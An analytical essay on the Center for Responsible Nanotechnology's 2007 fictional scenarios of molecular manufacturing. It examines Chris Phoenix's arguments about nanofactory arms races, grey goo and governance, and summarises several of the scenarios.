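# The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's 2007 scenarios of molecular manufacturing, and Chris Phoenix's part in them

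## Molecular manufacturing, CRN and the 2007 workshops

In December 2007 the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN), a small non-profit group, published eight short fictional scenarios about the next fifteen years, its main project of that year. Each traced a different route to molecular manufacturing, which means building products, including more manufacturing machines, with nanoscale machinery that places molecules precisely. Nobody could do this in 2007, but Mike Treder and Chris Phoenix, who had founded CRN five years earlier, thought somebody soon might. They also thought the consequences for armies, economies and privacy would be severe enough to justify planning well ahead.

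### The nanofactory

By 2007 the word "nanotechnology" covered everything from the printing of computer chips to parts of biotechnology. *Nano Tomorrows*, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's introduction to the scenarios, complained that almost anything small and interesting went by that name, and said that much of it was harmless. It focused on something narrower, a tabletop machine called the nanofactory, in which vast arrays of tiny devices would fasten single molecules together. The machine could build a duplicate of itself in less than a day.

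The idea came mostly from the engineer Eric Drexler, who popularised it in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and worked out the engineering in *Nanosystems* (1992). Phoenix and Treder (2003), in *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology*, described how such a factory would work. It might be the size of a microwave oven. Inside, rows of molecular fabricators would make very small blocks, and other machinery would join those into bigger and bigger blocks until the product was finished. Engineers in the field call this convergent assembly. The fabricators would be fixed in place and draw power from the factory, so they could not work outside it. Phoenix and Treder intended this design to avoid "grey goo", the best-known fear about the technology at the time, in which runaway self-copying machines consume the natural environment. They thought grey goo unlikely but possible. A 2004 paper by Phoenix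 and Drexler also stressed the advantages of desktop factories over microscopic self-replicating machines, according to the Foresight Institute's *Feasibility of Molecular Manufacturing*.

In *Revolution in a Box*, Jamais Cascio (2006) interviewed the two founders by email for the website WorldChanging. They told him that an early nanofactory should be able to make laptops, phones, cars and home appliances, but that food and medicine would have to come later. Both need a large variety of organic molecules, and food also contains water, a small molecule that would float around and clog the machinery.

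Most of what CRN hoped for and feared follows from a nanofactory's ability to build another nanofactory. If each factory, including every new copy, takes a day to copy itself, one factory becomes two after a day, four after two days and 2ⁿ after n days. After thirty days there are 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion. Phoenix also gave the figure of a billion factories in a month in *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014*, the charity evaluator GiveWell's notes on an interview with him. CRN called this kind of growth exponential manufacturing. Drexler estimated a shorter copying time of about an hour, in which case the thirty doublings would take thirty hours.

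The calculation assumes that every factory has enough raw material and power and makes only more factories. If each weighed ten kilograms, the billion factories on day thirty would contain ten million tonnes of material, half of which would have to arrive on the last day. A billion is therefore an upper bound, but an owner who ran out of supplies after two weeks would still have about sixteen thousand factories.

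Researchers disagreed bitterly about whether anyone could build the first one. Between 2001 and 2003 Drexler argued in print with Richard Smalley, a chemist who had shared a Nobel Prize. Smalley held that a molecular manipulator's fingers would be too fat to fit around a chemical reaction and too sticky to let go of the atom they carried. Drexler and his colleagues replied that the ribosome, the part of a living cell that builds proteins, has neither problem. Paul Burrows, a guest contributor to the trade magazine *Small Times*, wrote that few areas of technology had generated as much "visceral argument". In *Time and Nanotech*, a letter to the magazine *The Scientist*, Phoenix acknowledged that some prominent researchers denied that one could be built and that many others were unsure.

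Congress told the US National Research Council to look into the matter, and CRN later relied on the result. *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), a chapter of the council's larger review of the federal nanotechnology programme, endorsed self-assembly, in which molecules settle into ordered structures by themselves, as a way to make materials and devices of moderate complexity. The council's committee declined to give a verdict on factories of the kind Drexler proposed. It wrote that the technical arguments used accepted science, but that experiments had not yet demonstrated many of the key concepts and nobody could reliably predict the speed, error rate or energy efficiency of such systems. It compared the work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on rockets and to studies of space elevators. That comparison supports both optimism and doubt, since rockets have flown but nobody has built a space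 elevator. The committee recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations.

According to a note on Phoenix (2005), in *Developing Molecular Manufacturing*, CRN presented an earlier version of the paper, by request, to a National Academy of Sciences committee in February 2005, in preparation for that review.

### What CRN wanted before 2007

Treder and Phoenix founded CRN in December 2002, with Treder as executive director and Phoenix as director of research. It had no paid positions. According to Phoenix's biography on the news site Nanotechnology Now, he took Drexler's class at Stanford in 1988, worked for six years as a software engineer and then moved into research on dyslexia before turning to CRN full time.

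The founders placed their policy between resignation (giving up on managing the technology) and relinquishment (giving up the technology itself). They told Cascio that molecular manufacturing should come "as fast as it can be done safely and responsibly". They wanted speed because they thought the technology was dangerous. In their view, the only realistic alternative to responsible development was irresponsible development by somebody else, so delay by careful people would achieve nothing. By "responsible" they meant taking precautions against an arms race, preventing a monopoly by any one nation, bloc or corporation, and spreading the benefits widely so that no "nano-divide" opened between rich and poor. They also wanted sensible global rules on environmental effects and some protection for people against economic upheaval.

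CRN addressed readers who would prefer to ban molecular manufacturing as a precaution. It argued that a strict precautionary principle, which requires inaction wherever action might pose a risk, ignores the risks of inaction. CRN accepted a weaker version, which calls for seeking the least risky plan that is realistically feasible.

Two of these aims conflict. Preventing a monopoly means letting many people have nanofactories, and a nanofactory can make weapons. In their 2003 paper, Phoenix and Treder had tried to resolve this by restricting what nanofactories could make rather than who could have them. Factories could spread without limit, even into homes, as long as each built only approved designs. Before every job, the factory would contact a central library and accept only a file with the library's cryptographic signature. A factory that lost its connection could disable itself permanently.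 Designers would build their products from blocks of about a billion atoms each, and the design software could prevent them from using anything smaller. These blocks would be several times smaller than a bacterium but too coarse to assemble into a new, unrestricted nanofactory. Phoenix and Treder thought that even children could safely invent robots within these limits.

In the same paper, Phoenix and Treder argued against stricter control and explained why they wanted wide distribution. A population that could see the technology's benefits but not get them would create a black market. Worse, once one nanofactory existed, a second, independent project would be "both far easier and far more dangerous" than the original. They proposed to remove the motive for a second project by letting people use the first nanofactory. They left the questions of who would build that nanofactory and who would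 head the central authority for later papers.

In other statements from that year, Phoenix leaned towards international control. The Kurzweil Library's *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003), which summarises an article in a newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists, quotes him as having very little doubt that the technology would arrive within three decades. He said it might take only ten years and would probably require some sort of international administration. Two months later, in the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's *CRN Issues Call for Global Administration of Molecular Nanotechnology* (2003), Treder asked for a special administrative system. He said the world did not need it yet, but it would take time to create.

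In *The Need For Limits*, Phoenix (2006) pointed out that many plans for dealing with molecular manufacturing, including CRN's own, assume they will operate within a larger system, such as the rule of law. A central library of approved designs works only to the extent that someone can make people use it, and people with an unrestricted nanofactory might be strong enough to make their own law.

He then considered what might hold such people back and found each check inadequate. He thought Enlightenment values had flourished in a period when machines made each worker several times more productive and therefore valuable. Full automation would end that, so the values might not last. This is a very large historical claim to make in a few sentences, but the rest of the essay does not depend on it. Ordinary goodness would not be enough either, because a few cheats soon draw others into cheating.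 Digital abundance had already produced spam and viruses. He expected rivalry between leaders, the check most common in political theory, to be unstable and to end with one winner.

The world still needed a most-powerful system that would limit itself as well as everyone else. Phoenix listed several candidates: Drexler's "Active Shield", a standing technological defence; an artificial intelligence to govern humanity, which others had proposed without explaining how to build limits into it; and his own earlier suggestion of a government of people who had accepted changes to their biochemistry that would dampen some human impulses. He admitted that all of these had problems. He was more favourable to the writer David Brin's idea of reciprocal accountability, but it depended on sustained public attention and the ability to trace acts to the people who committed them, and he doubted that ordinary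 people's voices would still matter to the powerful once production needed almost no labour. He offered no solution, and ended the essay by asking how to develop a system of near-absolute power that would not become corrupt.

In the interview with Cascio, published in the same season, the two founders moved some way from the central library of 2003. They said that even a locked-down planetary dictatorship would not be safe, because nobody could count on its rulers to be sane. They also argued that criminalising open-source designs while bootleg factories circulated would probably leave the weapons in place and deprive the world of some of its defences. A thousand people or groups with unrestricted access would already be a substantial danger, they said, and a million, or even a billion, might not be much worse. They did not rule out regulation from above, and expected to need a mixture of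 approaches. By 2014, Phoenix had reversed his position on which path of development was safest.

### How CRN made the scenarios

CRN formed a Global Task Force in August 2005 to help answer such questions, and it grew to more than sixty members. According to *New nanotechnology analysis* (2006), a CRN press release, the plan from the start was to define the dangers first. The members began by writing essays, and the journal *Nanotechnology Perceptions* published eleven of them in March 2006, including "The Need For Limits". The scenarios were the next large project.

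Scenario planning is an older technique than nanotechnology. Planners write several different futures, each consistent with itself, and test a strategy against all of them, with little attempt to forecast which will happen. CRN advised governments and organisations to look for responses that would work in several scenarios, because a response that seems robust in one may be dangerous in another. Phoenix and Treder's restricted nanofactory is an obvious candidate for such a test. It looks sensible if one accountable body has the first factory, but much less so if two hostile governments each have one.

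The first public notice was *Treder's CRN Develops Nanotech Development Scenarios*, a short item published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies on 24 January 2007. It reported that a dozen experts from four countries had worked with CRN under Treder's direction, and that Cascio had conducted the workshop. Both men were fellows of the institute. The participants had set their scenarios around 2020.

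CRN then brought in more people through what it called virtual workshops, held over several months by teleconference, internet chat and shared documents. It drew on more than fifty people from six continents, but the group was probably less broad than that suggests. Most participants already belonged to the Task Force, according to CRN's project page, which a blog reposted under the title *Nanotechnology* (2013), so they were largely people who had joined CRN to study the effects of this technology. The introduction to the scenarios also describes the fifty as "potential collaborators" and lists a working group of thirty, which is likely the better figure for those who did the writing and arguing.

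The list of thirty includes Treder, Phoenix, Cascio, the police specialist Tom Cowper and the writer Natasha Vita-More. Drexler is absent, as are Robert Freitas and J. Storrs Hall, two other researchers on molecular manufacturing, although both had contributed essays in 2006. CRN described its team as specialists in policy, technology and economics, which fits a project concerned more with what societies would do with nanofactories than with how to build one.

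CRN gave the participants a single guideline, to expect nanofactory technology no later than 2022, and left everything else up to them. In the announcement, which ScienceBlog carried as *Scenario Series Depicts Nanotech Revolution*, Treder called fifteen years "arguably optimistic" but "by no means outrageous", and CRN cited four recent events in support: the National Research Council's review; a request for proposals from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, for fabrication with fine tips at the threshold of atomic precision; the British government's announcement of grants to teams developing nanomachines that would build materials molecule by molecule; and a new document, *Technology Roadmap for Productive Nanosystems*.

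The review, solicitation, round of grants and plan show that funders had become interested, but they are weak evidence for a date. CRN fairly summarised the review as a call for experimental research, but left out the committee's finding that nobody could predict what such systems would achieve. The roadmap has a similar difficulty, which CRN's readers had already heard about. *Productive Nanosystems* (Allis 2007), the feature essay of CRN's October newsletter, stressed that the document was a guide to developing nanosystems capable of atomic precision more generally, not a roadmap for molecular manufacturing. Damian Allis, a chemist at Syracuse University, called the difference "largely semantic", but he also wrote that fully developed molecular manufacturing far exceeded current understanding in any of the physical or natural sciences. His caution is worth more here than an opponent's would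 be, because he did research on molecular manufacturing and wanted it to succeed.

The guideline made more sense as a rule of the exercise, because fifty people who first had to agree on whether nanofactories were possible would never have reached the question of what to do about them. But since CRN had supplied the date, the scenarios are not independent estimates of when the technology would arrive.

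The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN) called molecular manufacturing a "critical uncertainty", a scenario planners' term for a development that matters greatly and whose course nobody can foresee. On CRN's premises, the technology was clearly critical, because it would change transport, energy, information networks, business and war all at once. CRN was uncertain about precisely how it would emerge, but wrote that people could expect it relatively soon. A sceptical chemist in 2007 would have said that the large uncertainty was whether it would emerge at all, a question the workshops did not address.

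The organisers insisted that the scenarios were neither predictions nor outcomes that CRN desired. They wanted a "springboard" for policy discussion. *Secret military nanotechnology development* (2007), which opened the series on the nanotechnology news site Nanowerk on 12 December, stated plainly that the texts were fiction. All eight appeared on Nanowerk and on CRN's own site, and CRN planned to print them in *Nanotechnology Perceptions* from early 2008. They were titled "Secret Military Development", "Positive Expectations", "Negative Drivers", "Presidential Commission", "... And Not a Drop to Drink", "A Goal Postponed", "Newshound Notebook" and "Breaking the Fever".

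Little is documented about Phoenix's part in the scenarios. The January notice names Treder as director and Cascio as the person who ran the workshop, but does not mention Phoenix. He is listed among the thirty members of the working group, without a stated role. The December announcement quotes Treder, Cascio (CRN's director of impacts analysis) and Jessica Margolin (its director of research communities), but not Phoenix, its director of research. Nanowerk published the opening scenario under the working group's byline, and no source credits Phoenix with writing any of the eight scenarios.

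His public work that autumn was technical. Nanowerk's *CRN nanotechnology conference presentations online* (2007) lists his talk on the history of nanotechnology "from 1959 to 2029" at CRN's September conference, where Jack Smith, another member of the working group, spoke about seeing the future of the field through storytelling. In October Phoenix live-blogged the whole conference that launched the roadmap. He had published on the design of safe nanofactories, so he may well have advised the group on what a nanofactory could and could not do. That is a guess based on his job and earlier papers, since the published record shows only that he was a member.

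## Scenarios of secret programmes and arms races

Four of the scenarios concern a danger that Phoenix had written about since 2003. He thought molecular manufacturing could start an arms race between states, and that this race would be more likely than the nuclear arms race to end in war.

### Phoenix's argument

He explained his reasoning most clearly in his 2014 interview with GiveWell. Nanofactories copy themselves, so a country that got them well before its rivals could soon have enough new weapons to defeat those rivals. Attacking with such weapons would be much easier than defending against them. The weapons would be so varied, and change so fast, that governments could no longer rely on mutually assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither side attacks because each can annihilate the other. A government that foresaw this might join the race or strike first. It might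 wreck a rival's technological base, or impose very intrusive surveillance, to stop the rival from building nanofactories.

Most of this was already in the 2003 newsletter article that the Kurzweil Library reposted. Phoenix expected new weapons to arrive so quickly that governments would be less able to monitor one another or predict what an enemy could do next. He thought a side with a temporary advantage would be tempted to use it, and that the result would be either global domination, with the winner denying the technology to everyone else, or a series of increasingly destructive wars. He tentatively suggested that a single international development programme might be the safest course.

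Phoenix and Treder made their boldest claim in a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic, where they wrote that "even a few months' advantage could be decisive". They guessed that a nanofactory might duplicate itself and all its supporting equipment in as little as a few days, though they called this speculation. If it took three days, a rival who started three months late would be thirty doublings behind, which in theory is a factor of a billion. But they also expected software to take most of the effort in developing "smart" weapons, and a country could multiply its factories this quickly and still lack a working guidance system. Their claim therefore depends on the leader having prepared its designs beforehand, as they acknowledged.

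Gubrud (1997), of the University of Maryland, had already doubted in *Nanotechnology and International Security* that anyone would get such a lead. Gubrud thought that developing the technology early would be very expensive and developing it slightly later much cheaper, so even countries that couldn't afford a crash programme might not be far behind. Nuclear weapons would still deter attack until the new technology was very refined, and politicians in a democracy would probably lack the nerve to attack a large nuclear arsenal even then. Although Gubrud disagreed with Phoenix about the lead, both expected much the same war. Gubrud thought several countries would get molecular manufacturing at about the same time and each would feel pressure to rearm first. Once their forces were close together at sea and in space, whoever struck first would have the advantage.

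Phoenix and Treder replied that if everyone expected the first country with nanofactories to attack its rivals at once, that country would know it was first, because otherwise it would already have been attacked. It would also know that this certainty was temporary, so it would strike immediately. The argument works only if the first country would always be that ruthless, because a country that came second to a hesitant one would also conclude, wrongly, that it was first.

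Phoenix was less sure about attack and defence in 2006 than he later became. In "Military Implications of Molecular Manufacturing", which Nanotechnology Now published that July, he described flying guns the size of hummingbirds, each weighing well under a gram, which could recognise people and shoot them with poisoned bullets. Unprotected humans would be "utterly vulnerable", and a government might have to keep its own civilians behind a nearly airtight seal. He thought a surprise attack with unfamiliar weapons would probably overwhelm the defence. But he wrote that a detailed analysis was impossible, since nobody knew whether sensors could detect robots smaller than a wavelength of light or whether armour could stop their projectiles. He also mentioned dirt as a possible defence, since it had worked well as a shield in the First World War. By 2014 he had few such doubts, although he had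 already known in 2006 about the reasons he gave (the scale, quantity and variety of the weapons).

He also argued that deterrence would fail because many countries could join a nanofactory race, whereas the Cold War had two main players, who reached rough parity. Nuclear weapons are expensive, slow to acquire and fairly easy to track, but in the chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic he and Treder claimed that a starter nanofactory would be easier to smuggle than a stick of gum. In Nanotechnology Now he added that the new weapons, unlike nuclear ones, would be easier to use than to stockpile. The new weapons would soon become obsolete, and police forces as well as armies would want them. He also warned against taking comfort from six decades without nuclear war, because on several occasions a single lucky person or event had prevented an attack.

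Trade might stop restraining governments as well. In *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology*, Treder (2005) argued that countries able to make everything they need from local materials would have less reason to stay on good terms. In the 2008 chapter, the two founders added that a victor with nanofactories could rebuild quickly, so destruction would be less of a loss to it, and that robots could occupy territory without risking its soldiers.

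Phoenix thought war could also start by mistake. He expected the small machines of rival powers to be mixed together over the same ground, and sooner or later one side would wrongly believe it was under attack and strike back. The only stable arrangement he could identify in 2006 was a single power with enough sensors and weapons to stop anyone else from developing the technology. He thought this would require so much oppression that it would end in disastrous corruption.

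Phoenix did not regard any of this as certain. He told GiveWell that people had left many dangerous uses of biotechnology alone, and that petrol might once have sounded terrifying too, but its use as an incendiary had never become a major threat.

### Why he ranked grey goo lower

Phoenix thought the public worry about grey goo was a distraction. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's *Gray Goo Is A Small Issue* (2003) replied to a *New York Times Magazine* article published the same day. It explained that a goo robot would have to copy itself, survive outdoors, move around, turn whatever it found into raw materials and power, and carry a computer big enough to store its own blueprint. A nanofactory does not forage for materials or power, so nobody would create grey goo by accident.

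Someone might still make grey goo on purpose. In 2006 Phoenix thought it would be a poor weapon, harder to guide than a germ and slower than a device built only to destroy. In 2008 he and Treder named irresponsible hobbyists, apocalyptic sects and blackmailers as possible makers, and thought that cleaning up an outbreak would probably be impossible with the technology of the time. In 2014 he still believed that someone would eventually try. His ranking of the dangers was therefore based mostly on motive and timing. Armies would want ordinary weapons that don't copy themselves, and the first nanofactories could make them, whereas goo would need years of difficult further engineering for very little gain.

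### Two American governments that keep a secret

In Scenario 1, "Secret Military Development", the United States has molecular manufacturing three years before any other country but gains very little from it. Nanowerk published the scenario in full.

In early 2011 insurgents send several hundred drones made with fabbers, the scenarios' word for 3D printers, against an American base near Kandahar. Each carries a small explosive, but most fail to go off. In early 2014 attackers use hundreds of printed drones to spread a virulent influenza in New York, Washington, Houston and Los Angeles. Quarantines and a quick treatment limit the deaths to a few thousand, but Congress hastily passes the Fabrication and Bioterror (FAB) Act. It covers advanced desktop fabricators, biomedical laboratories and the engineering of organisms, in language so vague that researchers fear it also outlaws new methods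 of building with DNA. Printer manufacturers must install oversight software, even in machines they have already sold, and new controls on laboratories stall American bioscience for months.

In May 2015, after a complaint from the chipmaker Intel, the FBI arrests the operators of a non-profit laboratory in Colorado for making microchips by DNA-controlled fabrication. Prosecutors accuse them of conspiring with Iranians. In 2016 the Supreme Court overturns the terrorism and conspiracy convictions by six votes to three, but upholds those under the FAB act, and dozens of community laboratories close or go underground. By then the president has ordered a large, secret molecular manufacturing programme.

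The secret programme succeeds in February 2017. Its researchers want to build several more generations of the machine over the next year, but the managers insist on tests, and production begins only in April 2018. After that, new devices go from proposal to deployment in about six weeks. The president fears a public that has learned to associate "molecular" and "fabrication" with terrorism, and forbids any action that would reveal the programme unless the gain passes a threshold of "minimum strategic advantage". The precedent is the Second World War, when the Allies limited their use of decoded German messages to hide that they had broken the Enigma cipher. In 2019 the government uses the technology to spy at home with millions of tiny bugs, many disguised as the radio tags on consumer goods.

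China's own secret programme, running since 2012 and undetected by the CIA, succeeds in early 2020. That August, China invades and disarms North Korea in the "Six-Minute War". Thousands of small drones descend on the missile bases, and a retaliatory nuclear strike fails to launch. The invasion wins worldwide approval. In January 2021, hobbyists in Austin, Texas, look into the odd behaviour of tags on their cereal boxes and find the American bugs. Investigators soon work out how long the United States has had the technology.

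Some of this supports Phoenix. Attack easily beats defence, and North Korea's nuclear weapons do not save it. But he and Treder thought a lead of a few months could be decisive, and in this story the American lead of three years is not. The American factories could multiply, but the president does not want to use them openly and does not know of a rival to forestall. The story is also a counterexample to the founders' reasoning about who is first. Nobody has attacked China by early 2020, so by that reasoning China could conclude that nobody else has nanofactories, although the United States has had them for three years. However, the story stops in 2021, soon after each country learns what the other has, so the war Phoenix feared might still follow.

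In the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's *And Not a Drop to Drink* (Scenario 5), another American government hides a success. Singapore buys half its water from Malaysia through two pipelines, which terrorists badly damage in 2009. The two countries fail to agree on repairs or a new contract. Singapore imposes severe water rationing and invests in filters made with nanotechnology, with a small share of the money going to general-purpose molecular manufacturing. By 2015 it has a limited version that can mass-produce filters. It sells filtration plants across Africa and Asia but refuses to license factories in China and some other countries unfriendly to the United States.

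In late 2016 a brain disease appears in the regions that use the filters. The filters stop most pathogens, but a rare virus gets through in a capsule that protects it from later treatment. Rioters destroy several plants in Africa. The United States wants a new group within the World Health Organization to regulate the filters, but Singapore refuses, complaining that its American and Russian competitors only want to suppress its industry. In 2017 China begins selling suspiciously similar filters, which also spread the disease. Two years later Singapore introduces general-purpose nanofactories.

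The United States then tries to impose international rules on all nanotechnology, and in doing so reveals that it has had molecular manufacturing all along. It also discloses patents it had kept secret on national security grounds. These cover the Russian, Chinese and Singaporean filters and Singapore's nanofactories. American holding corporations sue for tens of billions of dollars.

The hidden lead ends in a lawsuit. Singapore and China threaten force for years, but no nanofactory power tries to destroy another's industry that way. Regulation does badly in this story, believably, because the country proposing it is also a competitor with a secret stake in the outcome. This is awkward for CRN, which had wanted international administration since 2003. The ending is closer to what Treder predicted about interdependence. By the early 2020s, people in regions that can make their own water and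 energy are asking why they should obey a distant government, and the world breaks into smaller political units. Treder had warned of civil wars and hostile tribes, and in the story some conflicts flare up while others die down.

### A rival that was weaker than it looked

Scenario 4, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's *Presidential Commission on Molecular Manufacturing Analysis*, is written as an official summary dated 14 August 2019. The United States is in a "struggle over dominance" in nanomanufacturing, and a commission charged with explaining how this happened finds three causes.

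In one scenario, open-source design software spreads through schools from 2008, and cheap home fabbers follow in 2010. Manufacturers spend the next five years fighting their users over copied designs. When the private company Zyvex achieves a breakthrough in 2015, it markets its early systems to fabber enthusiasts and ignores established producers, so many corporations and government agencies are slow to accept them.

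In 2013 Russia deploys a network of small surveillance machines along the Chechen border, and the Pentagon credits the network with raising the capture rate of guerrillas by 500 per cent. The machines are really microtechnology, but they make Russia look like the leader in nanotechnology. In July 2015 the CIA concludes that the Russian programme is achieving very little and is mostly propaganda. The Pentagon disagrees. Somebody leaks the CIA's report in late 2016, and later events seem to confirm it, but the impression that Russia is ahead still influences American security analysts for the rest of the decade.

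The commission puts most of the blame on American policy, which it calls "the key element". Political leaders ignored years of warnings and, when they considered nanotechnology, treated it as a pollution problem. In February 2012 a medical journal attributes 5,200 deaths to nanoparticles released during an antiviral campaign against bird flu. Later research attributes the deaths to rare sensitivities and careless contractors, but by then the Environmental Protection Agency has imposed strict rules, which also hurt solar energy. There is almost no federal support for innovative research from 2012 to 2017. The commission unanimously concludes that this gap made every other problem worse.

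Phoenix's argument also applies when a government is mistaken about a rival, since a government that wrongly believes it is behind has the same reasons to race as one that is behind. The Russian part of the story illustrates this fairly well. It also shows how hard such a mistake is to correct, because the best available intelligence was right but did not settle the matter. But nobody in the story strikes first, and the false belief about nanoparticles probably does more damage than the one about Russia, since it stops the research for five years.

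The commission's outlook deserves some suspicion. By "mistakes" it largely means that the United States ignored the technology and then fell behind. It applauds a new "NanoManhattan Project" and worries that the money will come too late, but never asks how Russia or China might respond. Phoenix would have seen a state crash programme as part of the danger.

### War without a known attacker

Of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's scenarios, *Newshound Notebook* (Scenario 7) comes closest to what Phoenix feared. It consists of dated notes by someone following the news from 2013 to 2018. In late 2013, protests spread through China among people the economic boom has left behind. The government responds with mass arrests and public executions, which turn much of the middle class against it, and by 23 August 2014 the People's Republic no longer exists.

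Early the next year it emerges that China had been working on desktop nanofactories since about 2010 and was close to success. A few hundred experts now have all or part of the plan in their heads and on their hard drives. Some approach the United Nations, which is too bureaucratic and offers too little money. Many go to the Pentagon and some to Russia, while others scatter across Europe, Asia, Africa and South America. A few work on clean water or on removing carbon dioxide from the air, and for a while the diarist is hopeful. By January 2017 it seems clear that most of the money is going to weapons.

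On 15 March 2018 tens of thousands of small drones attack two cities in Pakistan and largely destroy them. Thousands of people die and half a million lose their homes. Nobody claims the attack or can trace it. World leaders condemn it but take no steps towards arms control. At the end of April Israel and Iran go to war, mostly with weapons from nanofactories, and by 7 May millions have probably died. The diarist is reminded of the start of the First World War.

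The failure of deterrence is convincing here. Retaliation can deter only an attacker who expects to be identified, and the weapons in this story are too easy to make in secret for that. Many players have access to the technology, as Phoenix predicted, and no defence appears to work. But no country has a decisive lead, and no one strikes in order to keep one. This is closer to Gubrud's version, in which several powers develop the technology at about the same time. The escalation most needs explaining, but the diary gives no reason why an anonymous attack on Pakistan should lead to war between Israel and Iran six weeks later.

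### What fiction can test

Phoenix argues from incentives, but if readers find it believable that the president in Scenario 1 holds back nanofactories for three years, then a large lead need not produce an attack. The argument also needs premises about what leaders know, how they think voters will react and how much risk they will take. The United States set a real precedent for restraint from 1945 to 1949, when it was the only nuclear power and did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve its monopoly. Phoenix could reply that the American arsenal was small in those years, and that nanofactories would have removed that limit.

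The scenarios are fiction, so they cannot show how likely their events are. The drones reach North Korea's missiles in time because the writers decided that they would, and most of the writers already took such weapons seriously. The writers also decided what happens to the cities in Pakistan. Neither story is evidence that attack beats defence, a question that Phoenix said in Nanotechnology Now would be difficult or impossible to answer without real systems to test. One of the four stories ends in a catastrophic war, but this does not mean that the chance of war is one in four.

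The stories are better suited to the use that the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology recommended, which was to try out one policy in several of them. Phoenix's 2003 idea of a single international programme is a good policy to try. In Scenario 7, there is an opportunity for it in June 2015, when the Chinese experts go to the United Nations, and a better-funded offer might have kept many of them together. It would be much harder to arrange in Scenario 1, where both China and the United States have secret programmes by the end of 2014. Phoenix foresaw this difficulty in the article that the Kurzweil Library reposted, where he said that a country with an established programme of its own would be less likely to join. If he was right, the best time to propose a joint programme is before any country has much to give up, although governments are least likely to believe they need one then.

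## Scenarios of gradual, emergency and delayed arrival, and how the eight compare

In "Positive Expectations", "Negative Drivers" and "A Goal Postponed", whether and how molecular manufacturing arrives depends on hobbyists, a disease and a shortage of money. Armies have no leading part in any of the three.

### Plastic printers first

The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's *Positive Expectations* (Scenario 2) begins in early 2008 with the release of RepRap, an open-source 3D printer that can make many of its own parts. Critics mock it because it is slow and still needs a few components from a shop, but hobbyists and students start dozens of similar projects within months. Start-ups soon sell fabbers for a few hundred dollars. At first, shipping a plastic object halfway round the world is cheaper than printing one at home, but rising fuel costs, carbon taxes and trade disputes narrow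 the difference. In 2011 an international group publishes a common standard, Openfab, so that parts and designs for one machine will work in others.

In 2013 a solar company publishes a modification for making solar cells at home. The cells are inefficient but so cheap that they become very popular. A year later Intel gives away the design of a low-power polymer chip, and its sales of silicon chips grow as a result. In Scenario 1, Intel responds to small-scale chipmaking by complaining to the FBI. Communities build their own data networks from routers with less than two dollars' worth of parts. By 2018 Chinese crews are making most of the components for solar-powered "smart roads" on site.

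Fabbers both slow and help molecular manufacturing. They meet many of the needs that would otherwise have justified the cost and risk of developing nanofactories, but they also give researchers a familiar way to describe designs and a record of dead ends to avoid. The scenario gives no date for the first nanofactory, but it is closer to maturity when it arrives than it would otherwise have been, and its products fit Openfab equipment. Worries about public safety limit the spread of unrestricted machines, but most people are satisfied with home nanofactories that use certified, ready-made components called "nanoblocks". No arms race or ultra-intelligent AI follows immediately, and one disappointed futurist finds the outcome "a little boring".

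Nanoblocks closely resemble the building blocks in Phoenix and Treder's 2003 plan. In the story, though, the blocks come ready-made, so somebody must own machines that can make them. The writers don't say who the owner or the certifier is, which Phoenix and Treder had also left open.

The story fits their argument about black markets rather well, because its characters go around official controls that keep them from something they badly want. In 2014, researchers report a treatment for Alzheimer's disease in which doctors use magnetic fields to steer drug-carrying "microbots" through the blood. American regulators can't decide whether the microbots themselves are drugs, and the trials stall. Patients travel to Singapore, Thailand and India, and later board cruise ships that offer the treatment in international waters. The restriction on nanofactories causes no such trouble, because people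 still get most of what they hoped for.

The lack of an arms race is harder to believe. Cheap printed goods might well weaken the commercial case for nanofactories, but Phoenix expected governments to race for weapons, and home printers that make plastic goods would do little to deter them.

### A crash programme after a pandemic

The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's *Negative Drivers* (Scenario 3) starts with a disease called "the Rot". It appears in remote parts of China in August 2009, and officials mistake it for bird flu. In October the World Health Organization urges a quarantine on travel to and from China, but most countries keep importing Chinese goods. The virus survives on synthetic fibres, and clothing carries it to Walmart shops across the United States. About a tenth of each country's population dies, including thirty million Americans, and the worldwide toll is close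 to half a billion.

Every country then stops buying from China. China calls in its American debts, the dollar crashes, and oil producers refuse to sell to the United States on credit. In 2012 the Gates Foundation offers $25 billion for molecular manufacturing research if the government matches it, with a third of the total reserved for communicable diseases. Congress debates for four days and adds $50 billion. The $75 billion funds a "Molecular Manufacturing Manhattan Project" and is divided among medicine, energy and manufacturing.

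The medical work produces results first because it relies largely on existing materials science, and a vaccine is ready by August 2014. The first nanofactory follows in 2016. It is as big as a cargo container, mainly because the project's advisers think people will feel safe with something that size. It can supply most of a neighbourhood's goods for more than a year without refilling. A self-copying model appears in early 2018, and by 2019 Hitachi has one that fits on a kitchen counter.

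A national crash programme would normally have worried Phoenix, but this one is public and meets civilian needs. No rival responds with a weapons programme, perhaps because the most likely rival has lost a tenth of its people and most of its trade. The pandemic has not made the world peaceful, and a war in Iraq pauses for just over two days when the vaccine is announced. Yet nobody in the story uses a nanofactory to make weapons, even after the factories can copy themselves.

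The factories also spread surprisingly slowly for machines that can copy themselves. Two years after the first self-copying model, the narrator says analysts are still discussing whether personal nanofactories will appear all over the world. The scenario gives no copying time, and shortages of material or the limits on early home models might explain the delay. Still, the factories spread at a pace closer to that of a new phone than to the rapid growth that had alarmed CRN.

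### Success that gets in the way

In *A Goal Postponed* (Scenario 6), nobody has a nanofactory by 2022, although the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology had told the participants to expect one by then. The researchers fail to build one because they are so successful at other things.

In 2011 the company Zyvex builds flat structures on silicon with every atom in its intended place. Other laboratories assemble DNA into increasingly large shapes, which by 2017 reach a tenth of a millimetre across and are visible to the naked eye. By 2018 static structures with billions of precisely placed atoms are almost commonplace, and this work has greatly improved sensors and electronics. Because a machine costing $10,000 could already build billion-atom structures in a week by 2015, most scientists find the idea of building with molecular machines uninteresting.

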